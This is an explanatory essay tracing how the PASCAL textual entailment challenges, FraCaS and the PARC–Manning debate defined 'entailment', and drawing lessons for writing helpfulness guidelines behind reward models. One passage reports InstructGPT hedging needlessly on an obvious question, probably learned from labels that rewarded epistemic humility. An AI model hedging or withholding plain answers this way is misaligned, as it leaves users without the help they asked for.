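# What the dispute over defining textual entailment teaches about specifying helpfulness for reward models

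## What are textual entailment and reward models, and what does a guideline do in each?

Textual entailment holds between two pieces of text when someone can infer the second from the first. Since 2005, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, have run shared tests of whether programs can draw the same inferences as people.

A reward model is a program that scores an AI assistant's answers to questions. Developers train the assistant to write answers that score well. To train the reward model, annotators, the people who label data, read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the model learns to predict their choices.

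In both fields, a guideline tells annotators what to mark. Entailment researchers had to say what "infer" meant, just as developers of assistants have to say what "helpful" means. People can use either word long before they can define it, and entailment researchers argued in print for years over how to define theirs.

### Text and hypothesis

The first shared test was the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, which a European research network called PASCAL sponsored. In the opening paper of PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini call the first member of a pair the text, or T, and the second the hypothesis, or H. One of their illustrations concerns a program that answers questions. Someone asks what Peugeot manufactures, and the program finds a sentence that might contain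 the answer:

T: Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory.

H: Peugeot manufactures cars.

The organisers judged that T entails H, so that is the answer the program should give. The entailment here runs only one way, since nobody could work out from H that Chrétien had visited anything. The organisers hoped that a single test of this kind would serve many applications. For instance, a news summariser should drop a sentence that the rest of the summary entails, and a good machine translation and a good human translation of the same passage should entail each other.

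Whether H follows from T depends on how strictly "follow" is defined. T strictly entails H if H is true in every possible situation in which T is true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) states this definition in terms of possible worlds and distinguishes it from entailment in formal logic, which must hold whatever the non-logical words mean. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is thin" because the inference would work with any other adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only if "thin" and "overweight" keep their ordinary meanings. Strict entailment holds those meanings fixed, so it covers both inferences.

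Strict entailment does not cover the Peugeot pair, because a company can own a car factory and make no cars. The plant may stand idle after its renovation, or another manufacturer may rent it. Most readers of a news story would not think of these situations, but either one would make T true and H false, which is enough to rule out strict entailment.

Readers draw the inference anyway, by supplying a premise that T leaves out, that companies with car factories make cars, and treating the exceptions as too unlikely to matter. *Defining Textual Entailment*, a 2018 paper by the philosopher Daniel Korman and three co-authors, collects cases like this. In one, the text is "There are Algerians in Paris" and the hypothesis is "There are Algerians in France". Paris could in principle come to belong to another country, so the text doesn't strictly entail the hypothesis, but people who know where Paris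 is will infer it at once.

Strict entailment can also allow inferences that ordinary readers would reject. If T contradicts itself, no possible situation makes T true, so none makes T true and H false, and T strictly entails every sentence. In an example from Korman and colleagues, the claim that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York strictly entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas, which no reader would infer. The strict and ordinary notions therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. The first challenge adopted the ordinary notion, in a one-sentence definition that relied on how people typically interpret a text.

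### From two answers to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the reward-model pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It starts with a prompt, the user's question or request. A language model writes four to nine answers to the prompt, and an annotator ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and other labeling work. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one.

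The next step turns these pairs into a reward model. The team took a language model that it had already trained to follow instructions, removed the final layer, which predicts words, and had the model produce a single number instead. At first that number means nothing. Training gives it a meaning by way of a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

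P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73 percent. A gap of two points gives 88 percent, and a gap of three gives 95 percent. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score.

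Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the annotators' choices. This measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, 0.69 when the two scores are level, and 1.31 when the chosen answer trails by one point. Training adjusts the model's parameters over thousands of pairs to lower the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends Bradley-Terry for the simple loss it gives, not as a full account of why preferences vary.

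If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, this loss is lowest when the formula also gives 70 percent, which happens at a gap of about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 found the choice close or 70 firmly preferred A and 30 firmly preferred B. In practice the division is usually harder to see, because Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, to save money. The model therefore has to combine what it learns from many similar pairs.

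In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as. This step uses no human labels, so the annotators' comparisons affect the assistant only through the reward model.

Developers have added a good deal to this recipe since 2022, including training on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. But *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses the Bradley-Terry objective to train reward models on human preferences.

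The chosen answer in a preference pair need not be good. Lambert stresses that it is only better than the alternative shown, perhaps because it is clearer or less wrong. An entailment label applies to a single T and H, whereas a preference label ranks one answer above another, and both may be poor.

### Agreement beyond chance

How would anyone know whether a guideline works? One common check gives the same items to two annotators and counts how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who toss coins between True and False will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the part of the agreement that chance would produce:

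kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first RTE challenge, two annotators agreed on roughly 80 percent of the pairs. The challenge aimed for equal numbers of True and False pairs, which puts chance agreement near 50 percent and gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The PASCAL organisers reported the same figure and called it moderate.

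The balance of labels strongly affects how much agreement to expect by chance. If 90 percent of the pairs had been True, two annotators who answered True nine times in ten without reading anything would have agreed 82 percent of the time, so an observed 80 percent would have been worse than chance.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported only a raw agreement rate of about 73 percent among the annotators who produced the training data. (The match with the 73 percent for a one-point gap is a coincidence.) If chance agreement is one half, kappa is about 0.45. Lower agreement among the preference annotators does not necessarily mean they were more careless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, observe that preference data typically has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately want different things from an answer. The standard theory treats each label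 as one random draw from the preferences of a whole population. On that view, some disagreement is information about people's preferences, and a guideline that removed all disagreement might discard that information.

Kappa also cannot show whether annotators followed the guideline. Two annotators who both always favour the longer answer will agree perfectly, even if the guideline specifies a different criterion.

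### Where the guideline enters

In textual entailment, the definition and the guideline are nearly the same thing. The PASCAL organisers called their definition operational and said that it corresponded to the criteria they gave annotators. Korman and colleagues call such definitions the cornerstone of annotators' instructions, and note that researchers use the resulting labels to develop, train and test their systems. An annotator with a strict guideline marks the Peugeot pair False, while one whose guideline is based on typical readers' judgment marks the same T and H True. Both have followed their instructions correctly, but a program that reasoned strictly and without error would be marked wrong on this pair if it were tested against the second annotator's label.

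In reward modeling, the guideline applies when annotators compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects their own preferences as well as their contractors', because they wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments also shaped by cultural context and time pressure, and warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

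Yet a standard reward model is not given the guideline itself. The loss above includes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. If two guidelines lead annotators to the same choices on every training pair, they produce the same training data, even if they differ sharply on cases no annotator saw. The model's scores in those cases then depend on whichever pattern it happened to learn from the labels.

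InstructGPT offers a likely example. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed some of the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their instruction to annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a proper sense of what one does not know. Annotators may therefore have tended to prefer hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. Hedging suits hard questions but is irritating when the answer is obvious, and the labels can't convey that difference unless enough pairs in the data show it. The team did not test their suspicion by training a second model under a different guideline, and they said that the effect of different instructions on the data and the final model needed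 more study.

AI models now do part of the annotators' work. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label cost a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Developers of the latest models have not made public how they balance the two. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but have less systematic bias. An AI annotator can take a written principle as part of its input, and Anthropic has used this method, which it calls Constitutional AI, to produce preference pairs for its Claude models. A reward model trained on those pairs still receives only the choices, not the principle.

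Rubrics change this arrangement more deeply, because the judge model receives the guideline every time it scores an answer. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for one prompt, and the judge checks the answer against each. In the simple version that *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out, the reward is the share of criteria that the answer passes, so eight passes out of ten give 0.8. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted version and notes that a pairwise choice collapses every criterion into one comparison, whereas a rubric records which criteria the answer met. The judge still has to interpret the rubric. One that Lambert reproduces, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, requires exactly five artifacts, which anyone can count, but it also requires that the answer convey a sense of intrigue, which again depends on interpretation.

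The parallel between the two fields is an argument by analogy. Entailment researchers had to decide how strictly to read a text, how much knowledge to assume in the reader, and what to do with pairs that split their annotators. Anyone writing a helpfulness guideline has to decide whether an answer should do what the user literally asked or what the user evidently wanted, what annotators may consider beyond the text in front of them, and whose preference counts when they disagree. The claim, which could turn out to be false, is that each such decision, including any made unknowingly, changes the labels and therefore what a reward model learns to score highly. The analogy is weakest in that a fixed definition of entailment gives most pairs of T and H a right answer, while it is far less clear that any definition of "helpful" could do the same for two decent replies to the same request.

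## How did the first entailment challenges turn a short definition into labels?

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini designed the first PASCAL RTE challenge to end a duplication of effort. Question-answering programs, search engines and summarisers all have to handle the many ways people can say the same thing, but researchers in each area were working on this problem separately. They judged an inference method by how much it improved their own application, so methods from different areas were hard to compare, and a good idea in one area could go unnoticed in another. The organisers cited research on syntax as the model to follow, because researchers there already shared tasks that weren't tied to any one application.

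They proposed that all these applications need the same judgment, whether one text entails another. A search engine also needs it, to check that a document supports the statement behind a detailed query. If one program could make that judgment well, developers could use it in every application. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) compared the hoped-for "engine" to a part-of-speech tagger, the standard component that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on.

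This purpose favoured a definition that tolerated unlikely exceptions. Someone who types a question into a search engine usually wants the answer that a page makes very likely, and gains little if the program withholds it because of a far-fetched exception.

### The definition and the rules beneath it

*Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) Challenge* (Glickman, 2004), a call for participants sent to a mailing list, gave the earliest public wording of the task. It briefly described the task as deciding whether the meaning of one text "can be inferred" from another, and relied on examples to explain the rest. In one example, a text saying that Yahoo "took over" the search company Overture entails that Yahoo bought Overture. In another, a text saying that Reagan had announced he had Alzheimer's disease does not entail that he died of pneumonia complicated by Alzheimer's. Reagan had died that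 way three months before the call, so the label depended on what the text supports and not on what is true.

The workshop paper of April 2005 added people's interpretation to the definition, so that T entails H if H can be inferred from T "as would typically be interpreted by people". The organisers called this "somewhat informal". The phrase about people could apply to how they understand the two texts or to the inference itself, and the definition doesn't specify how sure the reader has to be.

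The annotators therefore worked with further rules, one of which was to ignore tense, because the text and hypothesis might come from documents written at different times. One published pair has the text "Cavern Club sessions paid the Beatles £15 evenings and £5 lunchtime" and the hypothesis that the Beatles perform at the Cavern Club at lunchtime. The label is True, even though the text is about the past and the hypothesis is in the present tense.

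Another rule made a pair False if T did not support every part of H. "Time Warner is the world's largest media and Internet company" does not entail that Time Warner is the world's largest company, although most of the words match.

Annotators also had to mark a pair True when the inference was very probable but not certain. In the organisers' example, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesús Posadas Ocampo and six other people, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994, but they labeled the pair True because the context seems to imply that he died in the year of the shooting. This rule is compatible with the demand for full support, because T has to support every part of H but need only make each part very probable.

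That still leaves pairs in which the text makes the hypothesis fairly likely, say six or seven chances in ten. The organisers told annotators to leave out vague examples like these, whose probability was above zero but not clearly very high. A data set without such pairs doesn't show where the line between True and False lies, so a program that requires 75 percent certainty could get the same score as one that requires 95 percent. Preference data can also lack these borderline cases.

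### How annotators built and filtered the pairs

The pairs came from seven settings, each imitating an application. For question answering, an annotator might run the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" through an online system and pick a passage in which Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visits Prague. The annotator would then turn the question and answer into the hypothesis that Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister. For information extraction, in which a program collects facts of a given type, such as who killed whom, a sentence about guerrillas killing a peasant yielded the hypothesis that guerrillas had killed a civilian. For search, annotators wrote queries as statements and chose texts from the results. For reading comprehension, they wrote the kind of statement a high-school test might include about a news story.

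Translation pairs matched a machine translation with a human one. Annotators also paired sentences from different news reports of the same event. In the last setting, they applied paraphrase rules that a program had collected, which could produce wrong results. For example, one rule turns "X was found in Y" into "Y contains X". Applied to a report that a girl was found in Drummondville, it produces the claim that Drummondville contains the girl. The organisers give this as a False pair.

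The annotators chose which pairs to include. They limited the number of very hard cases and tried to prevent shared words from giving the answer away, but several teams noticed that their choices still left a word-overlap pattern. The organisers admitted that the resulting mix did not represent how often each kind of inference occurs in practice, so a score would not predict how well a program would do in a particular application. This limitation matters because the test's whole justification was its usefulness to applications.

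The annotator who created a pair labeled it first. A second judge then labeled it from T and H, without seeing the source document, and agreed about 80 percent of the time, which gives the kappa of 0.6 mentioned earlier. The organisers discarded the disputed 20 percent. Then one of them removed pairs that might seem controversial, another 13 percent of the original total. This left 567 pairs for developing systems and 800 for testing them, which implies that the annotators had written roughly 2,000.

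Much of the consistency in the labels came from filtering rather than from the definition. Three participating teams later judged parts of the finished data. One agreed with the official labels on 95 percent of the test set, another on 96 percent of about a third of it, and the last on 91 percent of a sample of the development pairs. These figures are well above 80 percent, but the teams saw only pairs on which two people had agreed and to which an organiser had no objection. The figures therefore show that the remaining labels were reliable, but not that the definition would have settled the third of the pairs that the organisers removed.

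The organisers had good reason to be strict, because they wanted labels that different research groups would accept, and a test can be useful without covering every case. Developers of a reward model can also leave contested comparisons out of the training data, but users will still send the kinds of prompts behind those comparisons.

### What the first systems could do

Sixteen groups submitted systems. Half the pairs were True, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. On 800 pairs, a run needed more than 53.5 percent to beat random guessing at the 5 percent significance level. Most systems scored between 50 and 60 percent. Two groups tied for the best score among runs that answered every pair, at 58.6 percent.

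A program from Rada Mihalcea, a researcher who had not entered the challenge, scored 56.8 percent by measuring how many words T and H shared and feeding the result to a simple decision tree. Only the two leading groups beat it with a run that covered the whole test set, by about 14 pairs out of 800. Five of the submitted systems used logical provers, yet some of the best results came from programs that did little more than compare words.

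The pairs were hard to classify partly because of the knowledge they required. Lucy Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft went through the test set by hand and found that a perfect program could classify 37 percent of the pairs from sentence structure alone, and 49 percent if it could also consult a thesaurus. Difficulty also varied by setting. Accuracy reached 87 percent on sentences taken from reports of the same event, probably because two similar sentences about one event usually mean the same thing. Some systems scored above chance overall only because they did well in this setting.

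### New wording for old labels

On 12 April 2005, the workshop in Southampton held a half-hour panel called "What constitutes textual entailment?", subtitled "refining the task definition". The organisers wrote in their paper that the definition and the evaluation methods were "clearly not mature yet" and that they expected both to change.

The definition changed within months. In October 2005, the call for participants in the next round, *The Second PASCAL RTE Challenge* (Bar-Haim, 2005), defined entailment as holding when, "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The book-chapter revision of *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) used the same definition. The panel may have prompted the change, though the call gives no reason for it.

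The new sentence settles both questions the old one left open. "Typically" now clearly applies to the reader's inference, and "most likely true" states roughly how sure the reader must be. The 2005 paper had set aside how its definition related to formal theories of meaning. The revised chapter gives the possible-worlds definition and says that the two notions coincide in clear cases, such as the inference from "iTunes software has seen strong sales in Europe" to "Strong sales for iTunes in Europe". Beyond those cases, it accepts hypotheses that are highly plausible "for most practical purposes".

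Dagan and colleagues list four True pairs in which the entailment is uncertain, including the one about the cardinal. In another, the text describes Yemen as an Arab and Islamic state, and the hypothesis is that its national language is Arabic, which a reader infers from general knowledge about Arab countries. In the pair about Jakarta, the text dates the first settlements to "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD", and the hypothesis drops the "perhaps". In the last, the text reports a government claim that two out of three Americans are fat, and the hypothesis states this as a fact. The doubt comes from an assumption about the world in the Yemen pair, the writer's own hedge in the Jakarta pair, and the reliability of a quoted source in the last. All four pairs get the same label because the definition only requires the hypothesis to be "most likely true", and linguists criticised it for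 this sort of tolerance.

The labels did not change. The revised chapter describes the same 567 and 800 pairs and repeats the claim that the definition corresponds to the criteria given to annotators. Two definitions with different meanings could describe the same judgments because the guidelines had included the rule about very probable inferences from the start. In 2006 the organisers moved that rule into the definition. They also printed a rule on background knowledge that the workshop paper had left out, and replaced the Peugeot example with a safer one, in which a text that mentions "'The Scream' by Edvard Munch" entails that Munch painted it.

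### From RTE-2 to RTE-7

RTE-2 cut the settings to four: question answering, search, information extraction and summarisation. Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues (2006) wanted more realistic pairs, so in *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* they took most of them from the output of working programs, including the programs' mistakes. The organising institutions also checked one another's labels.

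In 2007, RTE-3 added longer texts, up to a paragraph, and a third annotator for every pair. Average agreement between two annotators rose to 87.8 percent, with a kappa of 0.75. But Giampiccolo and colleagues still removed 19.2 percent of the pairs because of disagreement, almost the same share as in 2005. The share did not fall partly because three people are less likely to agree than two. Annotators often disagreed because H was more specific than T, or because H stated as fact what T gave only as someone's opinion. The pair about overweight Americans, labeled True in the first challenge, has much the same problem.

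RTE-3 also slightly reworded the 2006 definition, replacing a typical reader who "would" infer that H is most likely true with a person with ordinary knowledge who "can infer" it. Taken literally, the new wording is looser, since a patient reader can infer many things that most people would not. But the organisers added no rule to go with the new verb, and by RTE-6 they had returned to the 2006 sentence.

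The largest change to the labels concerned the pairs marked "no". Until then, that label had covered both hypotheses that the text ruled out and hypotheses that it did not address. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated the two in an optional exercise within RTE-3. Voorhees (2008) reports in *Contradictions and Justifications* that only about 10 percent of the pairs were contradictions and that systems had trouble finding them. The exercise also asked systems to justify their answers, and six judges rated the justifications for clarity and correctness. Their ratings of the same justification differed significantly, and Voorhees concluded that the task needed a better description.

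RTE-4 moved to NIST's Text Analysis Conference (TAC) in 2008 and made the distinction between unknown and contradiction part of the main task. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) reports that half of the 1,000 pairs were labeled entailment, 35 percent unknown and 15 percent contradiction. One text says that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp. The hypothesis that it killed four boy scouts is unknown, because the dead may have been adults. Another text says that lower food prices had pushed inflation down, which contradicts the hypothesis that food prices are rising.

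Systems averaged about 51 percent accuracy with three labels, compared with 58 percent when the organisers merged contradiction and unknown back into a single "no". Annotators could now also disagree about whether H conflicted with T or T merely left H undecided. The split did nothing to clarify where entailment begins, because merging the two labels restores the old scheme exactly.

RTE-5, in 2009, used unedited texts of about 100 words. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues report in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that an expert could create and label about six pairs an hour, or label forty that someone else had written. They discarded around 25 percent of the pairs for disagreement and another 20 percent for breaking the rules for constructing them. They also tried a new format in which a system searched a set of news articles for every sentence that entails a given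 hypothesis.

That format became the main task in RTE-6 (2010) and RTE-7 (2011). A search engine picked up to 100 candidate sentences for each hypothesis, and the system had to say which of them entailed it. In the RTE-6 test set, annotators marked 945 of 19,972 candidates as entailing, just under 5 percent. A system that always answered "no" would have been about 95 percent accurate, so the organisers switched from accuracy to the F-measure, which is high only if a system finds most of the entailing sentences and wrongly accepts few others. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues reported a best score of 48.0 in *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, compared with 34.6 for accepting the search engine's top five sentences.

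| Challenge | What systems judged | Labels in the main task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 (2005) | 1,367 separate pairs | true, false | 58.6% accuracy (full runs) |
| RTE-2 (2006) | 1,600 separate pairs | yes, no | 75.4% accuracy |
| RTE-3 (2007) | 1,600 separate pairs | yes, no | 80% accuracy |
| RTE-4 (2008) | 1,000 separate pairs | entailment, contradiction, unknown | 68.5% accuracy (74.6% with two labels) |
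| RTE-5 (2009) | 1,200 separate pairs | entailment, contradiction, unknown | 68.3% accuracy (73.5% with two labels) |
| RTE-6 (2010) | sentences in news articles | yes, no | 48.0 F-measure |
| RTE-7 (2011) | sentences in news articles | yes, no | 48.0 F-measure |

The data changed with each challenge, so changes in the scores don't reliably measure changes in ability. Bentivogli and colleagues found that a simple word-overlap program scored 62.4 percent on the RTE-3 pairs and between 54 and 58 percent on the pairs from the other four early challenges, so RTE-3 was probably the easiest.

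Once the challenges used whole articles, the organisers could no longer drop awkward pairs, because they had to use the sentences the articles contained. Instead, three assessors judged every candidate and then met to correct their mistakes. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues reported kappa values above 0.98 for RTE-7 in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. Those values measure agreement after the discussion, so they are not comparable with the 2005 kappa of 0.6, which came from judges working independently.

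The RTE-7 instructions from TAC (2011) reversed the earlier rule on tense and required annotators to read each verb in light of the article's publication date. "The glaciers are retreating in the Antarctic" entails that ice is melting there, but a sentence about ice shelves that melted 9,000 years ago does not. A side task in the same challenge, which used entailment to check facts that other programs had extracted for a database, still ignored tense because the database's assessors accepted a former home as a person's residence. The same sentence could therefore get different labels depending on who was going to use the answer. In the side task, a text saying that Chris Simcox had lived in Tucson before moving to Phoenix entailed that he lives in Tucson.

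After October 2005, the organisers never changed the phrase "most likely true" or the assumption that the reader brings ordinary background knowledge. Neither the 2005 nor the 2011 guidelines gave a number for "most likely", and the threshold seems to have moved. In the first challenge, the text "Google files for its long awaited IPO" was labelled as entailing "Google goes public", although a company can file for a share sale and then call it off. In an example from the 2011 instructions, the text is about a trial expected to start on December 16, and the hypothesis is that the writer Orhan Pamuk went to court that day. The label is "no" because trial dates often slip, even though another article in the collection confirmed that the trial had begun on time. The change in the treatment of tense may explain some of this difference. The rest depended on annotators' estimates of how predictable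 such events are, and TAC conceded that "opinions may differ" on that.

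## Should entailment mean strict logic or what a typical reader would infer?

Annotators had to decide how likely was enough to count as "most likely true." Nine years before the first RTE challenge, researchers in formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning using logic, had built a test that mostly avoids that question. The test came from a European project called FraCaS, and it mostly avoids the question because a logician could derive nearly all of its answers from the given sentences.

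### Problems with every premise spelled out

Cooper, Crouch and colleagues argued in *Using the Framework* (1996) that drawing inferences is a large part of understanding language, not just a sign of it. They proposed testing programs by giving them text and asking whether a further claim follows from it. Each of their 346 problems has one or more premises, a question and an answer, usually "yes", "no" or "don't know".

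Unless a problem indicates otherwise, the program may use only the premises, so the researchers wrote out facts that any reader could have supplied. In one problem, the first premise is "A few committee members are from Sweden", and the question is whether at least a few are from Scandinavia. The answer is yes, but the problem includes two more premises to support it, both of which an RTE annotator would have taken for granted: that all committee members are people and that all people from Sweden are from Scandinavia.

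Much of the difficulty lies in small words. If few committee members, instead of a few, come from Portugal, it doesn't follow that few come from southern Europe, because many others may come from Spain. The FraCaS answer is therefore "don't know". The Swedish and Portuguese problems have nearly the same wording, so a program that counts shared words can't distinguish them. Cooper and colleagues also insisted on including inferences that fail, since a program that answered yes to everything would otherwise pass. About 59 percent of the answers are "yes", 28 percent "don't know" and 10 percent "no".

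Even here, some answers depend on ordinary reading. From "The really ambitious tenors are Italian", a program should conclude that there are really ambitious tenors who are Italian. This follows only if such tenors exist, which the sentence presupposes but doesn't assert, and the researchers accepted that presupposition. From "Few great tenors are poor", the program should conclude only that not many are. Most readers would also assume that some are, but the researchers didn't count that suggestion, so the answer leaves open that none are.

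### What an author is committed to

In June 2005, two months after the first RTE workshop, Richard Crouch, one of the FraCaS researchers, and two colleagues at the Palo Alto Research Center published *Local Textual Inference*, a critique of the new challenge. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) called the competition an excellent idea but wanted the organisers to say more precisely what counts as knowledge of language. They started by asking which claims readers can hold a text's author responsible for, based on the words alone.

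Some of those claims are entailments, which follow from what the author asserts and what the words mean. If Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John, because murder is one kind of killing. Negation reverses the direction. "Bill didn't kill John" entails that Bill didn't murder him, but Bill may have killed John without murdering him. Dropping a detail is therefore safe in a positive sentence but risky in a negative one, so a program that only checks whether T contains the material in H can get negative sentences wrong.

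An author also takes things for granted by choosing certain words or constructions, and these commitments are conventional implicatures. Anyone who writes "Kerry realized that Bush was right" is committed to the claim that Bush was right, and so is anyone who writes "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right". An ordinary entailment would not survive this negation. "Kerry didn't show that Bush was right" has the same grammar but carries no such commitment.

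Conversational implicatures rest on the assumption that authors say as much as they know. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, because authors who knew that all were killed would normally have said so. They can withdraw the suggestion without contradicting themselves by adding "In fact we fear that all of them are dead". Zaenen and colleagues recognised that such inferences can be wrong, but thought it reasonable to accept them unless the text cancels them, because an RTE pair comes with almost no context.

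That decision puts PARC outside the strict camp, because "some soldiers were killed" is still true if all of them were. The PARC researchers also accepted inferences that relied on calendars, basic geometry and stable facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq, though they wanted a clearer statement of which facts were allowed. They disagreed with the RTE organisers less about logic versus common sense than about whether a definition must state the grounds for allowing an inference.

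By that standard, the organisers had plainly mislabeled several pairs as True. One text reads "Green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain", and the hypothesis is that a green card is now difficult to get, but something can become harder to get and still be easy. Another text is about hippos that often come into conflict with people, and the hypothesis is that a hippopotamus attacks a human. "Conflict" is the more general word, so this is like inferring a murder from a killing. A third text reports that a statement, said to be from al Qaida, claimed the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh. The hypothesis is that a US citizen working in Riyadh has been kidnapped. Zaenen and colleagues were willing to trust a text's author, but not every source the author quotes, and they thought "claimed" might signal the author's own doubt.

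It is less clear whether these labels were errors under the organisers' own rules, which accepted very probable hypotheses. Few readers believe that green cards were ever easy to get, so that label is defensible. The al Qaida pair resembles the one about overweight Americans, where the organisers knowingly accepted a quoted claim as support for a fact. The hippo pair is the hardest to defend, since a conflict between hippos and farmers may be about trampled crops.

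Zaenen and colleagues also complained that labeling some pairs required more background knowledge than labeling others. They traced many of the odd cases to the practice of pairing news reports of the same event. In one such pair, the White House "failed to act" on the threat from al Qaida before September 11 in the text, and "ignored" the threat in the hypothesis. Both statements entail that the White House did not act, but neither entails the other because each writer added a different judgment of the inaction.

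They proposed keeping the pairs from real text and adding invented ones built around each kind of inference. They expected the objection that invented sentences are artificial. They replied that separating knowledge of language from knowledge of the world is artificial anyway, but that nobody would solve the problem without dividing it into manageable pieces. *Computing textual inferences* (Condoravdi, 2008) gives an example of the sort of pair PARC worked on. If Ed has been living in Athens for three years and Mary visited Athens in the last two, then Mary visited while Ed lived there. The inference requires some care with tenses and dates but no knowledge of Athens, and such a pair would not turn up by chance in newspapers.

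### Manning's case for natural judgments

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford University, published a reply in 2006. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) says he opposed a prescriptivist definition, one that lays down which inferences people may draw. By its account, Manning wanted the annotation task to be natural for untrained people, and wanted programs to model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. His abstract for a talk that April, *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), similarly describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with any common sense that requires.

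The two approaches treat the Peugeot pair differently. A writer who mentions Peugeot's newly renovated car factory is committed to the claim that the factory exists, but not to the claim that Peugeot makes cars there. On the PARC scheme, somebody has to decide whether "companies with car factories make cars" is a permitted fact, and then do the same for thousands of other premises. On Manning's approach, an annotator only has to notice that people draw the inference. That is quicker, and it suits the applications the organisers built the challenge for. But the label no longer records what kind of inference produced it, so nobody can tell from a program's score whether it fails on negation or on common sense.

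Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered Manning in *Circumscribing is not excluding*. That title fits much of their 2005 paper, where they mark off conversational implicatures but still admit them. It fits their treatment of the green-card and hippo pairs less well, because they argue that such pairs should not have been in the test.

According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, both sides preferred the word "inference" to "entailment" because the task had moved so far from what semanticists mean by entailment. The field never formally agreed on whether to define the task by strict logic or by what a typical reader would infer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe this as a choice between a precise definition that may be impractical and an organic one that may be ill-defined, and they observe that later researchers mostly chose the organic one.

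### What precision cost in the third challenge

PARC tested its approach in the RTE-3 challenge of 2007. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that translates T and H into a formal notation for what each author is committed to, then checks whether T's commitments cover H's.

The notation separates what an author vouches for from what the author only reports. For the sentence "Bush claimed that Iraq possessed WMDs", the program records that the author vouches that Bush exists and that he made the claim. It records the weapons separately, as part of the world as Bush described it. A program that treats the al Qaida text the same way will leave the kidnapping inside the claim, and so will not conclude that anyone was kidnapped.

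The program compares T with H by looking up their words in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. A text about a woman supports a hypothesis about a person, because "woman" is the more specific concept. The order flips with "all", so a text about all people supports a hypothesis about all women, but not the reverse. The program answers yes if it can account for every commitment in H in this way.

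The program answered yes to only 31 of the 800 test pairs, although the official answer was yes for 410. Of those 31 answers, 25 were right. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that were correct, was therefore 81 percent, and its recall, the share of the 410 that it found, was 6 percent. (Bobrow and colleagues give the precision as 84 percent, which is the average over the four settings.) A looser version allowed a verb in H to match any verb in T when WordNet had no match. It answered yes 52 times and was right in 37, so precision fell to 71 percent while recall rose only to 9 percent.

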